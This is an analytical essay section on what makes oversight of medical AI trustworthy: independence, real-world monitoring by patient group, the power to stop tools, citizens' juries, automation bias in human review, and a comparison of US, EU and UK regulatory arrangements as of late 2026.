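Few patients can test software or reopen an insurer's files, so most have to rely on someone to check for them. Oversight is legitimate when the body doing the checking has the independence, powers and public accountability to give people good reason to accept its verdicts. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals, developers and others that writes guidance on medical AI, had NORC at the University of Chicago survey a national panel. According to CHAI (2026), more than 80% of respondents said clear accountability would raise their trust, but no single institution stood out as the right overseer. Respondents preferred a mix of independent nonprofits, health systems and federal regulators.

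A seal of approval might raise trust even if the body issuing it approved everything, so the honesty test applies to overseers as much as to hospitals. Approval gives a patient evidence about a tool only if the overseer would probably have refused a bad one. She has reason to think it would have if the overseer meets six conditions.

### An overseer with no stake in the verdict

The body that judges a tool should have no financial stake in its decisions, and neither the developer nor the operator should choose that body. Medicare's WISeR pilot does not meet this standard, because CMS wants the savings and also polices the companies it hired to find them. CMS did send those companies warning letters, but an agency that runs a programme has reasons not to publicise its problems.

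An overseer fully independent of the companies that build medical AI and the hospitals that use it would be badly informed, because many of the people who understand the technology best work there. It would also need another source of funding. Fees from manufacturers pay for part of the FDA's device reviews, and taxpayers may not want to pay for all of them.

An overseer can take industry's money and advice without depending on its goodwill. For example, a developer can pay the same fee whether its product passes or fails, and the overseer can choose who tests it. Under European device law, the manufacturer instead chooses and pays a private certifier, known as a notified body, so a certifier with a reputation for strictness may lose customers to a lenient one. Public authorities supervise the certifiers, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

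### Performance in real use, by patient group

Researchers found the faults in Epic's sepsis model and the cost-predicting tool by looking at what happened to patients. Testing before sale can't replace this kind of check, because each hospital has its own patients, scanners and practices.

More than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, but US regulators have no central way to track how they perform in hospitals, according to Yesil (2026) in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor them. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards, so patients will have to wait some time for any figures.

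Breaking the results down by patient group is harder, because the groups are often small. Suppose a scan reader finds about 90% of cancers in Black women, and an overseer wants to measure that share to within five percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share found and n is the number of cancers. With p at 0.9 and the margin at 0.05, the overseer needs about 138 cancers. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, that requires results from about 23,000 Black women.

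A hospital that screens 500 Black women a year would need 46 years to collect enough data. A hundred such hospitals pooling their results would need less than six months, plus the time for missed cancers to come to light. A hospital that says its numbers are too small is therefore right, and this is the best argument for a national overseer that can demand data from every hospital.

### The power to stop a tool

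Good data protects patients only if someone can stop a faulty tool. At a conference described in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, asked, "Who has the authority?" The article distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending a tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to switch back on. The medical director in Ruth's case could suspend only her own hospital's copy, so a fault in the software itself would have continued everywhere else the tool was used.

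Stopping a tool can also lead to deaths. Patients with sepsis did better at five American hospitals when clinicians responded quickly to an alert, so switching off a system like that over a minor fault might do more harm than the fault. But fear of causing such harm could also make an overseer wait too long to stop a tool.

For this reason, the overseer also needs milder powers, such as restricting a tool to the machines it has been tested on, requiring a second reader, or allowing the tool only within a study. Draft guidance for the NHS would limit five tools that help read prostate scans to a two-year trial instead of full adoption, according to Yesil. The overseer should also make each operator plan how it would work without the tool, because nobody can safely order a hospital to stop using it once the hospital has let go all the doctors who could do the second reading.

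### A record of using that power

Suppose one tool in ten is bad, and an overseer has examined 100 tools and refused none. An overseer that catches half of the bad tools has a 5% chance of refusing any given tool, so its chance of refusing none of the 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. For an overseer that catches only one bad tool in 20, that chance is 61%. A record of no refusals is therefore about a hundred times more likely from the laxer overseer.

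This argument fails if bad tools are rare. If only one tool in 100 is bad, even the overseer that catches half of them has a 61% chance of refusing none. Judging overseers by the number of tools they stop might also encourage them to stop a few for show. A better record would list the tools the overseer stopped, the complaints it received, what it found and why it let a tool continue. A patient could then see whether it had ever closely examined a doubtful case.

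*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Companies start most device recalls themselves, sometimes only to correct the product. So the figures are good evidence that faults come to light, but weaker evidence that the FDA would act against a company that resisted.

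### A voice and a remedy for patients

Experts may check things that patients care less about. CHAI's respondents worried more about companies selling their health data than about biased algorithms, and 12% had never considered bias. An overseer that measured only accuracy and fairness would not address the sale of health data.

Patients also need a way to reverse a wrong decision and get compensation for harm. Under Coleman's rule, a remedy can make it sensible to rely on a tool by reducing what a patient could lose. If a quick appeal cuts her possible loss from nine times her possible gain to four times, the chance of success she needs to justify relying on the tool falls from 90% to 80%.

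Few people use the remedies they have, as the figures on Medicare appeals show, so the overseer shouldn't wait for complaints. In the earlier example, 99,800 people had their claims refused and never appealed. If the overseer had independent doctors recheck a random 1,000 of those refusals, it could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. If that share was high, the overseer could order the insurer to reopen the rest.

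The usual doubts about giving patients a voice are that they don't know enough and that a patient on a committee of experts has no real influence. The best test of the first doubt is the citizens' jury, which gives a small group of ordinary people time and expert witnesses, then asks them for recommendations.

### What citizens' juries asked for

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury of 18 people spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. They chose between three hypothetical systems. One was less accurate than a human expert and fully explained its decisions, one matched the expert and partly explained them, and one was more accurate than the expert and explained almost nothing.

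Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group noted in the kidney case that "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Only nine jurors chose the most accurate system for recruitment, and eight chose it for criminal justice.

In the 43-country hospital survey, by contrast, 70% of patients preferred a tool they could follow to a more accurate one they couldn't. The jurors had heard from experts and knew how accurate each system was, which probably explains much of the difference. In practice, someone has to establish that accuracy, so the jurors' preference makes independent testing more important. Most of the jurors came through a job website, though, and people who sign up for five days of discussion may not think like everyone else.

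Australia's national jury recruited more carefully. Its organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households and picked volunteers to match the population. In 2023, 28 people completed the 18-day process, which considered in which circumstances, if any, Australia should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that jurors welcomed this use on condition of strong governance. They asked for an independently governed charter for AI in health care, and for rules on fairness, patients' rights and evaluation.

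The patient organisation IPPOSI convened the Irish jury, whose 24 members sat from September to December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations and insisted that AI work alongside people, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Jurors supported the early use of low-risk tools under human monitoring. They also wrote an open letter to two ministers calling for an independent regulator and a commissioner, TechCentral.ie (2025) reported. They accepted automatic enrolment of health records for training AI if people are told clearly and can opt out, and they wanted a national strategy by early 2026, according to IrishHealthPro.

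All three groups accepted medical AI with conditions, and the Australian and Irish jurors separately arrived at the idea of an independent body. These recommendations don't suggest that the public is too ignorant or frightened to be useful.

The response to the juries was less encouraging. The British juries had the clearest effect. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, whose staff helped write up the juries, published guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, which advises organisations to fit the explanation to the setting. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026), the Australian organisers review their own jury and concede that the officials responsible for the relevant policies should have been more involved and should have committed themselves to respond.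 Nearly a third of jurors also thought they had too little time, and the organisers had not published who chose the evidence or what interests those people had. An editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that the jury would be of real value only if governments carried out its recommendations.

Ministers don't have to reply to an open letter either. Ireland has since named authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act, but it had to do that regardless of the jury. An overseer that wants to give people a real voice should promise beforehand to answer each recommendation publicly and explain any it rejects.

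### Evidence that critics can check

A distrustful patient has little reason to believe an overseer's summary of its own work unless people who share her distrust can examine the data behind it and publish what they find. Outsiders found the problems with Epic's model, the cost-predicting tool and WISeR, and in each case they needed records that patients couldn't see.

Developers object that giving critics access would expose trade secrets, and hospitals object that it would expose patients' records. But critics rarely need the source code. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model without it, and the court order in the UnitedHealth case covers documents but not code. Patients' records are a more serious concern, but critics can analyze them inside a secure system and take out only totals.

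The overseer also has to admit critics it would not have chosen. If it admits only friendly academics, the check does little for the people who most need it. For example, a patient group that suspects the overseer of protecting hospitals should be able to nominate its own statistician.

Some people will still say that the statistician is part of a conspiracy, but fewer people will listen to them if the evidence satisfies the many who doubt for ordinary reasons.

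### Whether human review catches errors

Surveys repeatedly find that the safeguard Americans ask for most is a person who checks the software's output. But in CHAI's survey, trust in insurers' use of AI stayed at around 28% even when a clinician reviewed the decision. Schabacker doubts that a nominal review offers much protection, since a clinician's brief look at an X-ray doesn't show the hospital how often reviewers catch serious errors.

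Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists thought the ratings came from AI, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
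|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. They might have done better with real patients, or they might have done worse, because a good tool rarely errs and people stop looking for rare mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found the same weakness in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound AI model raised that by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not clearly help.

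Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier in the later months, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes should test how well they work without it.

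Human review can be so fast that it is meaningless. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Ten minutes per claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna said that the system only matched codes, used no AI, and applied to treatment patients had already had. But a doctor signed each refusal, so an insurer using AI could review claims the same way and truthfully say that a physician makes every decision.

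Still, reviewers do catch errors. In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists found 20 breast cancers among mammograms that the software had marked as normal. The software helped radiologists more often, with 204 women diagnosed after it flagged mammograms that a radiologist had judged normal. In Texas, physicians reviewing WISeR requests approved many that had failed the first time.

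Whether a human reviewer reduces errors depends partly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. In a task where software outperforms doctors, a reviewer who overrules it freely will add mistakes. Patients may still want a reviewer who can listen to them and answer for the decision. A hospital that offers review for that reason should say so, and not present it as a way of reducing errors.

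### What a reviewer needs

For "a doctor checks every result" to be true as patients understand it, the doctor needs time, information and authority. Time is the easiest to measure, because software can log how long each case stays open. An operator that promises review could publish the typical time.

A person overseeing medical AI needs information to compare with its output. For a radiologist, that can be her own reading, made before she sees what the software marked. A claims reviewer needs the patient's records as well as the predicted length of stay.

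Authority means that the reviewer can disagree with the AI without being penalized. Staff held to a target like the one reported at UnitedHealth would have little authority, however qualified they were. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also mentions automation bias, but it does not specify how much time reviewers should have.

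An operator can also test whether review works by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. It would have to keep these cases out of real patients' care. An easier check is to compare how often the software is wrong with how often reviewers change its outputs. If an audit finds that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers change only 0.1% of its outputs, they are catching at most one error in 50.

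### Existing arrangements in December 2026

The FDA clears most AI devices by finding them substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, which often requires no trial in patients. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can order a recall. Much medical AI falls outside FDA oversight. Insurance claims software isn't a medical device, and in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Epic's sepsis model came into wide use without FDA clearance.

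Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, is even harder to oversee because it can answer almost any question. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after clearance. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports this approach but warns that badly judged rules would delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, but guidance doesn't bind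 companies as law does.

Insurers follow different rules. Since January 2024, Medicare's private plans have had to base each decision on the member's circumstances, and a physician or other qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS has told the plans that they can't end care solely because software predicted how long a patient would need it. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, and state regulators can inspect the tools. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such refusal personally. State insurance laws generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, which leaves out many Americans. All these rules rely on human review, but none sets a minimum time for it.

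The EU has the most ambitious law but has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for other high-risk uses, which include pricing health insurance, start on 2 December 2027. The bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines, which is one reason for the delay, and had published only one standard by October. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, had recommended the postponement.

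Medical devices may never come fully under those rules. The political agreement of May 2026 kept them in, and the law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question settled. But according to another firm, Osborne Clarke, a separate proposal to change device law would stop the high-risk requirements from applying to them directly. Germany's TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies that would then have less to certify, warned against such an exit in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Meanwhile, European device law applies, and from 9 December 2026 new EU liability rules will treat software as a product, which should make it easier for injured patients to claim compensation.

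Since June 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has required device makers to monitor their products more actively and report serious incidents faster. It tests a few AI products with developers and the NHS in a scheme called the AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. MHRA officials were still discussing a framework for generative AI with their American counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

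Private schemes fill some of the gaps. CHAI publishes model cards, standard summaries of what a tool does and how its developer tested it, which resemble the nutrition labels Schabacker wants. CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 asking hospitals to monitor their AI tools, assess bias and report safety problems confidentially. ECRI (2026) also extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August.

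Much of the oversight falls to hospitals. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals (*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Health Affairs, 2025). Sixty-five per cent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals probably have less protection. The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, so the true figures may be lower.

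| Arrangement | No stake in the verdict | Sees real use by patient group | Can stop a tool | Has visibly done so | Voice and remedy | Critics can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Mostly | Not yet, ECRI's system is in preparation | Yes | Partly, through recalls | Little | Summaries only |
| US rules on insurers' AI | Partly, since CMS also runs programmes | No | Partly, through penalties | Little | Appeals, which few use | Little |
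| EU device law and AI Act | Partly, since makers pay certifiers | Partly, through makers' reports | Yes | Device recalls, none yet under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Complaints and liability claims | Little |
| MHRA | Mostly | Partly, through makers' reports | Yes | Partly, through device recalls | Little | Little |
| CHAI and the Joint Commission | No, members include developers and hospitals | Asks hospitals to do it | No | No | Little | Model cards |
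| Hospitals' own testing | No | Some hospitals | Yes, their own copy | Rarely in public | Varies | Rarely |

No row meets all six conditions, and the last column is the weakest. Several arrangements could stop a bad tool, but hardly any would let a distrustful outsider see why they hadn't stopped one. The second column may improve first, if ECRI's dashboards separate results by patient group. Combining the arrangements doesn't solve the problem either, because those with the strongest powers mostly don't cover claims software or general chatbots.

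### Whether anyone reads the audits

An audit can protect patients even if few people read it. Few people read the Michigan paper on Epic's sepsis software, but they included Epic's customers, journalists and competitors, and Epic overhauled the model the next year. A developer that knows a hostile statistician may examine its work has a reason to fix faults before she finds them.

Patients can also rely on other people to read the evidence. A woman who would never look at a table of missed cancers may ask her sister, who is a nurse, or follow the advice of a charity that employs someone to read such tables. She then needs a reason to trust her sister or the charity, but she probably knows more about them than about a software company.

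This works badly for people with no nurse in the family and no charity helping them, who are often the people hospitals have treated worst. Publishing a file doesn't reach them. An overseer could pay community organisations to read and explain the audits, without controlling what they say, and could print the main figures on the appointment letter.

### Trusting the overseer instead of the tool

The other complaint about oversight is that it only moves the problem. A patient who doubts the software now has to decide whether to trust the body that approved it, and a distrustful public has little confidence in government or companies.

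She doesn't need to trust that body completely, though. In the earlier example, she needs a 90% chance of a correct reading and knows that half of all tools are right 95% of the time and half 75%. A sound overseer would pass 90% of the good tools and 10% of the bad. She fears that this one favors the industry and passes 90% of everything. If she is 75% sure that it is sound, she should expect a bad tool to pass 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 30%, of the time. A good tool is then three times as likely to pass as a bad one, so if hers passes, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 75%. Her estimate of a correct reading is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75%, which equals the 90% she needs. If she is more than 75% sure that the overseer is sound, she should accept the software.

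Evidence about one overseer is also easier to get than evidence about 1,600 devices. She would have to judge each device separately, but an overseer's conduct in one case gives her some evidence about the next. The overseer doesn't need a chain of further overseers above it, because critics can check it from outside, and courts and journalists can expose its failures. They make mistakes too, but they have different interests, and one company would find it hard to influence them all.

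If the overseer has never rejected a tool, or has turned away critics who asked for its data, she should be much less than 75% sure of it, and her distrust of the software it approved would be warranted.
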